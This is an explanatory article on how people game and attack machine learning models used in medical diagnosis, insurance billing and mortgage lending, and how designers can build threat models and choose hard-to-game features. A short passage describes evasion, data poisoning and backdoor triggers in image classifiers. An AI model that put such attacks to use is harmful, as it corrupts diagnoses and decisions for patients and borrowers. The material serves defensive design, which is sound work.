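# Gaming and attacks on machine learning in medicine and lending, and how to design for them

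## How these models decide, and how people change the answer

Machine learning models are computer programs that derive a rule from past cases and apply it to new ones. Hospitals, insurers and lenders use them to help decide whether a mole needs a biopsy, whether a claim gets paid and who receives a mortgage. Some work without human review. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, approved the first image-reading system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician, as Finlayson, Chung and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018).

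Money and treatment depend on what these models output, so applicants, clinicians, companies and criminals have reasons to change it. Two research fields study how they do so. Adversarial machine learning grew out of computer security and mostly treats the person who changes the data as an attacker. Strategic classification, which borrows from game theory, assumes the same person has ordinary reasons to want a favorable decision.

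### From features to a decision

A mole classifier takes a close-up photograph of the skin. Its features, the information that goes into the model, are the photograph's pixels. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues built one using photographs downloaded from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a public archive. Each photograph had a label, which is the right answer for that case, here "benign" or "malignant". They used about 85% of the photographs for training and kept the rest for testing. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model turns a new photograph into a score, such as a 97% probability that the mole is malignant.

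A heart-attack risk score can be much simpler. Its features might be age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Its label might be whether each past patient had a heart attack within ten years. The simplest version multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and training finds the weights. The clinic then picks a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. For example, the doctor might offer a cholesterol-lowering drug to patients whose score is 10% or higher.

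The features in a mortgage approval rule include declared income, a credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). The label is whether a past borrower defaulted. The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk of default is below its threshold.

Thresholds make small changes valuable. If the lender declines everyone above 5%, an applicant at 5.1% gets nothing and one at 4.9% gets the whole loan. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* gives the example of an applicant's ratio of debt to total credit, where a slight alteration can be enough to change the decision. An applicant at 2% has no reason to alter anything, and one at 30% may be unable to change enough to qualify. Borderline applicants should therefore be the most tempted to game the model, and in their cases a reviewer would also find it hardest to say that the decision was wrong.

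### Why a rule fitted to the past can fail

A trained model works only if new cases resemble the old ones, and using the model can change the new cases. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. An admissions office could use the number of books as a feature. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number no longer predicts how well their children will do.

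Economists described this problem in the 1970s. In a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control; this is now called Goodhart's law. A year later, Robert Lucas gave a reason in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. The patterns in economic data come from people's decisions, and people decide differently when the policy changes, so a model that forecasts well under the old policy can be useless for predicting the effects of a new one.

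Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2000, then applied it to loans issued from 2001 onwards. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors. A lender that sells a loan no longer bears the loss if the borrower defaults, and investors paid only for what they could verify, such as credit scores. Lenders therefore stopped collecting what a loan officer learns from an interview, such as that the applicant may soon lose her job. As a result, a borrower in 2005 was riskier than one with the same recorded features in 1999, because lenders had screened the earlier borrower more carefully.

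Falling house prices could also explain the model's errors. When Rajan and colleagues allowed for them and kept refitting the model to recent loans, about half of the error remained. They also fitted a model to the early years alone and tested it on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, where the average error was close to zero. Borrowers did not have to lie for the model to fail, because the lenders changed their behaviour. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes the lenders' incentive to issue loans that look good on the variables investors see, even when other variables look bad.

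### Gaming, improvement, sabotage and error

Inputs can change for several reasons, which call for different responses. Gaming is changing the inputs to get a better decision without changing the fact that the model should predict. Hardt and colleagues use the word only for conduct that breaks no rule, such as buying the books. A wider sense that includes lying about income is more useful to a designer, because both kinds of conduct damage the prediction in the same way. Improvement is changing the inputs by changing the underlying fact. Sabotage is changing the inputs, the training data or the model in order to make the answer wrong. Ordinary error is unintentional.

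| | Mole classifier | Heart-attack risk score | Mortgage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | A clinic alters a photograph so that an insurer pays for a removal | A patient who wants cheaper life insurance hides that she smokes | An applicant overstates his income |
| Improvement | None: no change to the photograph changes the mole | She stops smoking | He pays off a debt |
| Sabotage | A criminal alters images so that a hospital misses cancers | An intruder changes stored blood results to discredit a clinic | A rival plants false repayment records |
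| Ordinary error | Bad lighting hides an irregular edge | A laboratory mixes up two samples | A careful borrower falls ill and defaults |

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement precisely, using a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if the same person had changed a given feature. The change is improvement if it makes the outcome better, and gaming if it affects only the prediction. The paper also applies the test to whole rules, by comparing the average outcome before and after everyone responds to the rule. A rule that raises the average encourages improvement, and any other rule encourages gaming.

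The test is harder to apply than it sounds. Miller and colleagues describe an employer who scores programmers on their contributions to open-source software, which is code that anyone may use and edit. Skilled people may contribute more, or contributing may make people skilled. Records of past applicants could show the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions produces better programmers only in the second case. Asking whether a feature causes the outcome is also not enough. A credit score does not cause anyone to repay, but a rule that uses it may still lead people to become safer borrowers if the easiest way to raise the score is to pay bills on time and keep debts low.

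The words also carry a judgement, usually that of whoever runs the system. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from US medical billing. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised on its website against billing for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination, and recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Every code on such a claim is true, but an insurer may well call the practice gaming, while the doctor may see it as getting a patient the care she is entitled to.

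A saboteur gains only if the system fails, whereas an applicant who games it by inflating his income would be just as happy to qualify honestly. The failure can be narrow, such as a wrong diagnosis for one patient, or so general that the hospital can no longer rely on the system. A defence that makes manipulation cost more than a loan is worth may do little to stop someone whose aim is extortion or revenge.

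Ordinary error is the only one of the four that a standard accuracy test measures. The test counts mistakes on cases that arrive more or less at random, whereas an adversary looks for cases the model gets wrong and submits those. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that the alterations that fool a mole classifier have almost no chance of arising by accident. A model can therefore be highly accurate in testing and still be easy to fool.

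### Where an adversary can act

The input at decision time is the most accessible place to change a model's answer. The applicant fills in the form and the clinic takes the photograph, so neither has to break into a system. Security researchers call altering the input at this stage evasion. Some methods do not require knowing how the model works, only being able to submit cases and see the answers.

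An adversary can also insert or change records in the training data, which alters what the model learns. Researchers call this data poisoning. The effect appears later, possibly in decisions about people the adversary has never met. A hospital that pools images from many clinics, or a lender that buys repayment records, depends on the honesty of every contributor.

Finally, a supplier or an intruder can change the model's internal numbers or the code around it, including the free software libraries on which most such systems rely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by these points of access. Some attacks need more than one. In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a pattern in the training images and later adds the same pattern to a new image to trigger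 the wrong answer. An intruder could also change "decline" to "approve" in the lender's database without fooling the model, but the guide leaves such conventional break-ins to ordinary computer security.

The guide also describes defences but warns that most are based on experience and lack proof of security. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reported an assessment that attacks were more numerous and powerful than the available defences.

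### From spam filters to hospitals

Serious research on the problem began with junk email. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers defeated early filters by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks, and each round took more manual work. Existing methods could handle data that changed over time, but they did not account for changes made in response to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in which the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message through. The spammer gives up when the changes cost more than the message would earn, for instance because the edited email no longer sells anything. They then built a filter that accounts for those changes.

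Spammers and the people who filter spam have almost entirely opposed interests, but in school admissions and lending the two sides share some. A good student and a good college both gain when the college admits her. Hardt and colleagues made this the basis of strategic classification in a 2016 conference paper. In their model, the designer publishes a rule, people decide whether changing their features is worthwhile, and the designer chooses the rule with that response in mind. They hoped such rules could stay accurate when public, since secret rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. The theory is still developing, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats it as part of a wider study of predictions that change what they predict.

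Meanwhile, image recognition researchers had found that changes too small for a person to see could make a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image classifiers, give a confident wrong answer. In 2018, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues showed that this was also true of three medical classifiers, including one for moles. The following year, several of them published the policy argument in *Science* with legal scholars.

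The 2019 article argues that such attacks could plausibly appear first in medicine, for three reasons that reinforce each other. First, there is a financial motive. US insurers process billions of claims a year, and doctors and hospitals want to be paid more while insurers want to pay less. Upcoding, or billing for a more severe condition or a more expensive service than the care given supports, is already widespread. Second, the truth is often ambiguous. For many moles, no single expert can say for certain from a photograph whether the growth is cancerous, so reviewers would find little evidence of tampering if someone altered only borderline images. Third, medical software changes slowly. According to the 2018 paper, most US hospitals in 2013 still coded diseases with a system published in 1978, although its successor dated from 1990.

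Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. The obvious objection is that a fraudster who can pick a better billing code doesn't need to calculate invisible changes to an image. They respond with a scenario in which fraud escalates. If an insurer required a mole classifier's agreement before paying for a removal, dishonest clinics would first send in photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer would then start checking that each photograph belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because skin images can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. Clinics would have a reason to alter the genuine photograph only after those checks began. This is a forecast about incentives, and it depends on insurers blocking the easier frauds first. The evidence that people have a motive for fraud and that the models can be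 fooled is much stronger than the evidence that anyone will use this kind of attack.

The article has become a standard reference for later work, which has moved beyond images. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), for example, discusses the Finlayson experiments as earlier work and examines systems that ask patients questions.

### Judging a model after people respond

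Developers normally test versions of a model on past cases held back from training and choose the one that gets the most right. In adversary-aware design, a term that follows Dalvi and colleagues, they instead judge a model by how many answers it will get right once people know about it and have reacted to it.

The two tests can rank models differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender tries two rules on 100 past applicants. A rule based on declared income gives the correct decision for 90 of them, and one based on payroll records does so for 86. Brokers then learn what the lender looks at. Fifteen applicants whom the income rule would rightly have declined overstate their income and are approved, which leaves 75 correct decisions. Only three find a way around the payroll records, which leaves 83, so the payroll rule is the better one to use despite its lower score on past applicants.

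To make this calculation before launch, the designer has to estimate who will respond, how, and how much money or effort that will take. The result depends on the accuracy of those estimates and on what counts as a correct answer. Hardt and colleagues judge each person by the features she had before she reacted. That is right for the unread books but wrong for a borrower who has paid off her debts, because her risk has fallen along with her score. Miller and colleagues point out that methods that ignore this difference can produce rules that are too strict. A lender using such a rule would turn away people who would have repaid.

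## Working out who gains from a wrong answer, and how often they act on it

To predict how accurate a model will be after people respond to it, a designer must first work out who those people are. Security engineers do this in a threat model, a written statement of who might manipulate the system, what they want, what they can change and what money or effort that would take. A page or two is enough for a mortgage rule. A team that skips this step can easily spend its budget defending against an attack it has read about and fail to verify the income applicants report.

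### Writing the threat model

The designer starts with the decision and the money or care that depends on it, then traces each feature back to the fact it records and lists everyone who handles that information. Declared income, for example, goes from the borrower to a broker to a loan officer, and each of them can change it. The list also includes people who never see an application but supply the software, contribute training data or choose the threshold.

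The list should also record which wrong answer each party wants. A patient who hopes her insurer will cover a cholesterol drug would like a high heart-attack risk score, but a low one when she applies for life insurance. A check that looks only for suspiciously healthy patients would miss her if she exaggerated her risk to get the drug.

Then comes cost. Somebody who cared only about money would manipulate the model whenever

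(1 − p) × v − c − p × L > 0

where v is the value of the better decision, c is the cost of changing the feature, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss that follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a broker earns $4,000 on each approved loan, that altering a payslip takes $50 of effort, and that a broker who gets caught loses a licence worth $100,000. If the lender catches one altered payslip in 50, the broker gains $1,870 on average from each attempt. If it catches one in 20, the broker loses $1,250. Making the payslip ten times harder to alter would change the result by only $450.

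Real people are less calculating than the formula assumes. Many would never lie on a form, and some who do lie believe they are correcting an unfair rule. The formula identifies who has a reason to manipulate the model, but finding out how many of them do it requires evidence about their behaviour.

| System | Party | What they want | What they can change | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
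| Mole classifier | Patient | Insurance cover for removing a mole she dislikes | Which photograph she sends | An examination in person |
| | Clinic | Payment for more removals | The photograph, the billing code | Laboratory results on the removed mole, loss of licence |
| | Insurer | Fewer removals to pay for | The threshold, the rules on acceptable photographs | Appeals, regulators |
| | Intruder | A ransom, or harm to the hospital | Stored images, the model itself | Ordinary computer security |
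| Heart-attack risk score | Patient | A drug, or cheaper life insurance | What she says about smoking and family history | Blood tests, the risk of getting the wrong treatment |
| | Clinician | Treatment for the patient, a good performance record | Which blood pressure reading goes in the file | Professional duty, review of records |
| | Hospital | Higher payments for sicker patients | The diagnoses on the record | Billing rules, fraud law |
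| | Insurer | Higher government payments for sicker members | Diagnoses added after a review of old records | Government audits, lawsuits |
| | Drug company | More patients above the treatment threshold | The threshold or the wording of an alert, by paying the software supplier | Laws against kickbacks, independent clinical review |
| Mortgage rule | Borrower | Approval, or a lower interest rate | Declared income and assets, supporting documents | Payroll and tax records, fear of prosecution |
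| | Broker | Commission | The same items, for many borrowers | Loss of licence, lenders that drop brokers with bad loans |
| | Loan officer | A bonus for the number of loans made | The figures typed into the system | Logs of each entry, a second reviewer |
| | Organised fraudster | The loan money, with no plan to repay | Identities, employers, property values | Identity checks, property records, police |

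Insurers appear twice in the table, once as the operator of a system and once as a party trying to raise its scores. A team that works for an insurer will probably leave its employer off the list, so someone outside the company should read the draft.

### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is medicine's largest test of what happens when the people who supply a model's features also receive the money. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and in 2025 55% of those eligible were in a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, scaled by a risk score that predicts the cost of care by adding up weights for age, sex and diagnoses. Insurers and the doctors they contract with report the diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, by contrast, the government pays for each service, so a doctor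 usually gains little by recording another chronic condition.

Different people join the two programmes, so comparing their average scores would not measure gaming. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton instead used the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they had joined. Switching between programmes should not by itself have changed that average, but it rose as private plans gained members. They estimated from the rise that a person's score was 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than it would have been in traditional Medicare. The gap was wider where the insurer and the doctors were part of one organisation, which fits the idea that insurers want more diagnoses and have to persuade doctors to record them.

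The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, publishes its own estimate of the gap each year. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), it put the gap at about 14% for 2024 and projected 10% for 2026. It attributes most of the drop to a new version of the risk model, which the government phased in over those years to reduce the effect of coding differences. The law also requires the government to cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9%. That leaves the scores about 4% too high, which will cost $22 billion in 2026.

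Insurers vary widely around this average. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding fell short of the government's deduction, so the two together reduced those plans' payments. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional programme's level. Correcting every score by the average amount of gaming will therefore penalise honest insurers and still overpay the most aggressive ones.

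Insurers' supporters dispute the size of the problem. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an estimate by officials at the agency that runs Medicare that the difference is 1.5% to 2%. If that is what remains after the deduction, it would still cost roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year by simple proportion. If it is the gap before the deduction, the government already deducts more than enough to offset it.

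Neither Geruso and Layton's method nor the commission's can distinguish a false diagnosis from a true one that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded. The commission names both fuller records and fraud as causes and says that the available data are often not enough to separate them. The estimates do show how far a score can move when money depends on it. For a model that predicts cost, that movement is an error even if every diagnosis is true, because the added diagnosis raises the prediction without changing the cost of care.

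### The Blue Cross Blue Shield dispute

Hospitals have a similar incentive. For many inpatient stays, US insurers pay a fixed amount set by the patient's diagnosis-related group, and most groups have two or three levels of severity. A single secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after an operation, can move a stay to the next, higher-paying level. Hospitals now use AI software that reads notes and test results and proposes diagnoses that staff may have missed. Many of these diagnoses depend on a single laboratory value, according to Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026), which makes them easy for software to find.

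In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, published an analysis of what this costs its members. Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* reports that hospitals billed 37% of inpatient cases as medically complex at the start of 2023 and 40% at the end of 2025. The association estimates that the change cost its plans an extra $942 million. It attributes $653 million of that amount to secondary diagnoses without a matching change in care. This is about $11,800 for each of more than 55,000 additional complex cases, based on figures in Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI*.

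The association's analysts looked for diagnoses that lacked the usual treatment. Among major bowel operations, the share billed at the highest severity rose from 20.2% to 22.7%. Infobae reports that hospitals where coding had grown fastest diagnosed anaemia 38% more often than similar hospitals, but gave transfusions to a smaller share of those patients (16.9% against 19.3%). Intensive care use, repeat operations and length of stay were similar or lower.

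The transfusion figures are weaker evidence than they look. Mild anaemia seldom needs a transfusion, so a hospital that starts to record mild cases will see its transfusion rate among diagnosed patients fall even if all the new diagnoses are correct. An insurer could still object to paying more for patients who needed no more care, but the fault would then lie in a payment rule that rewards the diagnosis, since the hospital would have reported nothing false.

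Hospitals make roughly this argument. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the insurers' analysis, attributes the rise to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the transfer of simpler cases to outpatient clinics. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. That evidence is partly circular, because the index is an average of the payment weights that the disputed codes determine. The association made a better argument in its October reply, reported in World Journal's *藍十字藍盾協會：醫院用AI處理病歷 請款增逾9億*. It said that the real question is whether the patient's record supports the diagnosis, and that the insurers had not shown that the coding was wrong or that AI was responsible for the added spending.

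Companies that sell the software say it corrects years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Razia Hashmi, a Blue Cross vice president, conceded to reporters that there "may be an element of correct coding" but said she thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

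Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, calls the contest an administrative arms race, but some of the upcoding he has helped measure may be legitimate. He and his co-authors examined 38 million hospital stays in five states in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024). Highest-severity stays per capita rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019. A model fitted to the early coding practices predicted a rise of 13%, given the later patients' age, prior health and length of stay. The researchers call the rest upcoding, but they use the word for any systematic move to higher severity, including moves that describe the patient more accurately. They also treat their figure as an upper bound, since later patients may have been sicker in ways that the data did not record.

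The same study's data end before hospitals had today's AI tools. One code for a specific type of worsening heart failure appeared on 2.7% of heart failure stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019, so hospitals were evidently able to change their coding quickly without language models. AI may have made the work cheaper and faster, but an increase after 2023 is partly the continuation of an older trend.

An earlier Blue Cross study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on which hospitals changed between April 2022 and March 2025. The complex share of admissions rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. The first group was chosen for its growth, so a jump there was inevitable. It also started lower, as one would expect if its hospitals had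 been recording too little, but catching up cannot explain why it then overtook the rest.

Anaemia after childbirth followed the same pattern. Hospitals with rapid growth in the diagnosis recorded it in 4.0% of maternity admissions at the start and 12.3% at the end, while the rate at other hospitals went from 7.9% to 8.2%. Transfusions in the rapid-growth group rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%, although Wennberg and colleagues describe this as flat. The increase was still far smaller than the tripling of diagnoses.

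One Blue Cross insurer also compared the diagnoses with patients' charts. It chose a hospital system where the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases it examined met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, valid diagnoses covered at most 4.7% of maternity admissions in 2024, and better recording could account for less than a tenth of the increase. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute because it addresses the hospitals' question about the patient's record. But the insurer picked an extreme case, used its own reviewers and stood to save money if the diagnoses were rejected.

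The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues point out that the increase coincided with the spread of automated coding and of AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes. One seller of scribes advertises an additional $13,000 a year in revenue per clinician. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, an analyst describes six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes and says that coding intensity rose at all six. But coding intensity was rising almost everywhere, so that finding is hard to interpret without a comparison to similar hospitals that had no scribes.

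Levin, Crespin and colleagues, in *Methodologies to Measure Upcoding in Provider Settings*, reviewed 39 studies and found that most inferred upcoding from billing patterns without checking the codes against a trusted standard. Some insurers now act on such patterns by cutting payments for all high-complexity claims, according to TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts*. The American Hospital Association complains that they often do so without reading the records, and that several of the same insurers claim to have unusually sick members when the government is paying. A hospital that codes accurately loses money under these across-the-board cuts and may conclude that it has to code more aggressively to recover the loss.

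### Sponsored alerts and transplant lists

The drug company in the threat model has a real counterpart. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a US supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice, Practice Fusion had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid maker and in return let the opioid maker's marketing staff help design an alert that doctors saw while treating patients. The alert, which ran from 2016 to 2019, prompted doctors to assess pain and offered treatment options that did not follow accepted medical standards. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to pay the kickbacks.

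The sponsor in this case influenced what the software recommended without anyone falsifying patient data, so a hospital that checked every input would have found nothing wrong. The alert was a set of written rules, but a company could also pay to lower the threshold of a heart-attack score from 10% to 7%, and doctors would see only that more patients qualified for a drug. We can't tell from one prosecution how common such deals are, but the settlement covered kickback allegations about 13 arrangements for sponsored alerts, so the opioid deal was part of a line of business.

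Heart transplant lists show how clinicians respond when a rule counts the treatment they choose as evidence of how sick the patient is. US rules set a patient's priority for a donor heart partly by the drugs and devices keeping the patient alive. In October 2018 the organ network replaced its three levels of priority with six and changed which treatments qualified for each. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (Parker and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who joined the list before and after the change. Those who joined after it were more likely to have a balloon pump, a temporary device in the aorta that now earned high priority, and doctors asked for more exceptions to the rules.

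Patients' hearts are unlikely to have changed that much within a few months, so the rule probably changed the treatment. It is harder to say whether this was gaming. Some patients benefit from the pump, and a doctor has a duty to her patient. But the pump also carries risks such as bleeding and infection. If a doctor inserts one mainly to move a patient up the list, that patient bears those risks and someone else waits longer for a heart. The cost column of a threat model should include this kind of harm, because the person who decides to change a feature may not be the one harmed.

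### Loan officers, borrowers and lenders

Lenders record each entry in the application system and eventually learn who defaulted, while hospitals usually lack comparable data. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl used both kinds of data in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020). They studied a European bank that approved consumer loans by a score with a fixed cutoff and rewarded its loan officers for the volume of loans they made. When an applicant fell just short, officers often re-entered the data with different figures until the application passed. When the bank changed the cutoff, the repeated entries shifted to applications that fell just short of the new one.

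Loans that took several attempts defaulted more often than others with the same final score. Innocent corrections by loan officers, such as fixing a typing error or adding income that the applicant forgot to mention, would not explain this difference, so at least some of the new figures were less accurate than those they replaced. A threat model that covers only applicants would miss this, because the bank's own employees were changing the data and its bonus scheme had given them a reason to do so.

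Mark Garmaise looked for borrowers' own misreporting in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015). Honest reports of personal assets should fall just above a round number about as often as just below it, but in his mortgage data significantly more fell just above. Borrowers who reported amounts just above a round number were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a group where the average rate was 20%. Among borrowers whose assets the lender had not verified, the difference exceeded 40 points. Some people just above a round number told the truth, so the difference for those who lied must have been larger. The method misses people who invented an amount far from a round number.

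Both studies find manipulation concentrated around particular values, which gives a reviewer an easy test. If a histogram of scores or declared assets has a spike just on the favourable side of a cutoff and a dip just on the other, somebody is probably adjusting the figures. A smooth histogram is weaker evidence that nobody is, because a careful forger would choose a figure well past the cutoff.

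The list of who gains from a wrong answer should also include lenders. Rajan and colleagues' work on subprime loans showed that default models failed when lenders who sold their loans stopped collecting information that investors could not see. The 2015 version adds evidence that, as lenders sold more loans, the interest rates they charged came to depend almost entirely on the variables they reported to investors, such as credit scores, and they ignored other signs of risk. Checking applicants' documents would not have detected this change in lenders' behavior.

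### Fraud indices and surveys

The academic studies use data more than ten years old. Borrowers can now produce a convincing payslip, or have a language model rewrite a loan description, in minutes. For current figures, lenders have to rely on commercial sources. According to *Mortgage fraud risk decreased in beginning of 2026* (2026), a press release from the US property data company Cotality, about one mortgage application in 129 showed indications of fraud in the first quarter of the year. The company's risk index fell from 133 to 121 over the quarter. The rate was higher for investment properties (one in 44) and buildings with several homes (one in 29).

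Cotality links the fall to a rise in refinancing, and the share of applications for the riskier property types also shrank, so it does not show that borrowers became more honest. The index comes from software that Cotality sells to lenders, which scores applications for suspicious patterns and does not confirm fraud. Some flagged borrowers will have innocent explanations, and a good forgery may raise no flag, so the true rate could be higher or lower than one in 129. Cotality also benefits when lenders worry about fraud, though here it reported a decline.

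A much larger number comes from a 2026 Australian survey reported by Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Of 1,018 borrowers, 18% said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan application. Bank statements were the most common, and 6% of respondents had produced payslips or other proof of income. The research platform OurTop10, which ran the survey, did not separate people who falsified a document from those who used AI to prepare a truthful one, such as by tidying up a letter about their job.

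Among respondents under 30, 56% reported such use, as did 36% of those between 30 and 45. The overall rate could be 18% only if at least half of the sample was older than 45, unless OurTop10 weighted the results. A lender whose applicants are mostly young first-time buyers might therefore see more AI-made documents than the 18% figure suggests, but it would still not know how many were false.

A lender that receives 10,000 applications a year would expect 78 suspicious ones based on the American figure and 1,800 AI-assisted ones based on the Australian figure. The figures differ so much because they measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. Either could serve as a starting assumption until the lender checks a random sample of its own files.

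Investigations provide better evidence that some of the Australian documents are false. In February 2026 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia alerted authorities to a possible fraud ring that had obtained about A$1 billion in home loans, partly with the help of AI. In August AUSTRAC, the country's financial crime agency, analysed data from ten large banks and identified potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect loans. Common signs included inflated incomes and invented businesses. These are suspicions, not convictions, but AUSTRAC doesn't sell fraud software and so has no commercial reason to overstate the problem. Its chief executive said that the risk was not new and that AI had made fraud easier to commit at scale.

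AI lowers c, the cost of altering a document in the earlier formula. This matters little to a professional forger, whose costs were already small compared with the loan. It matters more to an ordinary applicant who is slightly short of the required income and previously lacked the skill to alter documents, as Karin Verspoor, a computing professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age. A threat model from a few years ago may therefore list the right people but badly underestimate how many of them will act.

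### Pixel-level attacks outside the laboratory

All of these cases involve false figures, selective diagnoses, chosen treatments or sponsored rules. None involves the invisible pixel changes that dominate research on mole classifiers. A doctored bank statement is loosely an altered image, but it is meant to show a false number that a human reader would also believe. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make the model give a wrong answer, and it need not deceive a person.

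Criminals outside medicine alter images to fool classifiers. Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected pornographic advertisements from social media whose makers had added noise, blurring or other distortion to get past automatic filters. The changes were obvious, but the advertisements still worked because viewers could recognise what they showed. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, found similarly simple tricks, such as altered logos, on fraudulent web pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The attackers did not need the mathematics that researchers use to find the smallest change that will fool a classifier.

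Crude distortion would be less useful to a clinic, because a dermatologist or claims reviewer may look at the same photograph. Invisible changes would avoid that problem, but the clinic would probably swap photographs first, as Finlayson and colleagues forecast. They knew of no pixel-level attack in health care in 2019, and none of the cases of medical gaming described here involves one.

The lack of known cases of pixel changes is only moderate evidence that none has happened. An insurer would notice an altered photograph only if it compared the file with the camera's original or tested it for tampering, and it has little reason to do either when the claim looks ordinary. The threat model for a mole classifier should therefore list pixel changes as possible but with no known cases, and rank them below swapped photographs and false billing codes. The ranking should change if the insurer blocks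 those easier methods, or if the adversary wants a missed cancer rather than a payment.

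## Choosing inputs by what they cost to change

A threat model estimates how hard it would be for each party to make the system give a wrong answer. The designer can make this harder by choosing different features, as a lender does when it uses payroll records instead of declared income.

### Two questions for each feature

For each candidate feature, the designer asks how easily and cheaply someone could change it, and whether changing it would also change the outcome the model predicts. *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data* (Kesari and Verstraete, 2025), a law review article on unusual credit data, gives examples that differ in how hard they are to change. An adult's height hardly changes, an advanced degree takes years, and switching web browsers takes one download. Gaming should concentrate on features that are easy and cheap to change, since nobody would earn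 a degree just to raise a credit score slightly. The article also describes insurers that give discounts for walking 10,000 steps a day. Walking probably makes a customer healthier, but she could also get the discount by fastening the step counter to her dog, which would not improve her health.

People can raise a step count in at least two ways, and many will choose the easier one. The designer should therefore find the easiest way to change each feature and ask whether that change affects the outcome. The table does this for nine features. Its entries are judgements about how each number is produced, and a designer should replace them with measurements where any exist.

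| Feature | Cheapest way to change it | Does that change the outcome? | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mortgage rule** | | | |
| Declared income | Type a larger number | No | Only after a check against another record |
| Income on tax records | Declare more to the tax office and pay tax on it | No, but earning more does | Substantial weight |
| Credit utilisation (share of a credit limit in use) | Ask the card company for a higher limit | No, but paying off debt does | Replace with the amount owed, averaged over a year |
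| Length of credit history | Join a relative's old card account as an "authorised user" | No | Count only the applicant's own accounts |
| Type of phone | Borrow one | No | Leave out |
| **Heart-attack risk score** | | | |
| Self-reported smoking | Say no | No, but quitting does | Confirm with a nicotine test when money depends on it |
| Blood pressure | Record the lowest of several readings | No, but treatment does | Average of readings taken at set times |
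| LDL ("bad") cholesterol, measured by a laboratory | Take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug | Yes | Substantial weight |
| Age | Forge an identity document | No | Keep, since few will try |

The heart-attack rows assume that the patient is applying for life insurance and so wants a low score.

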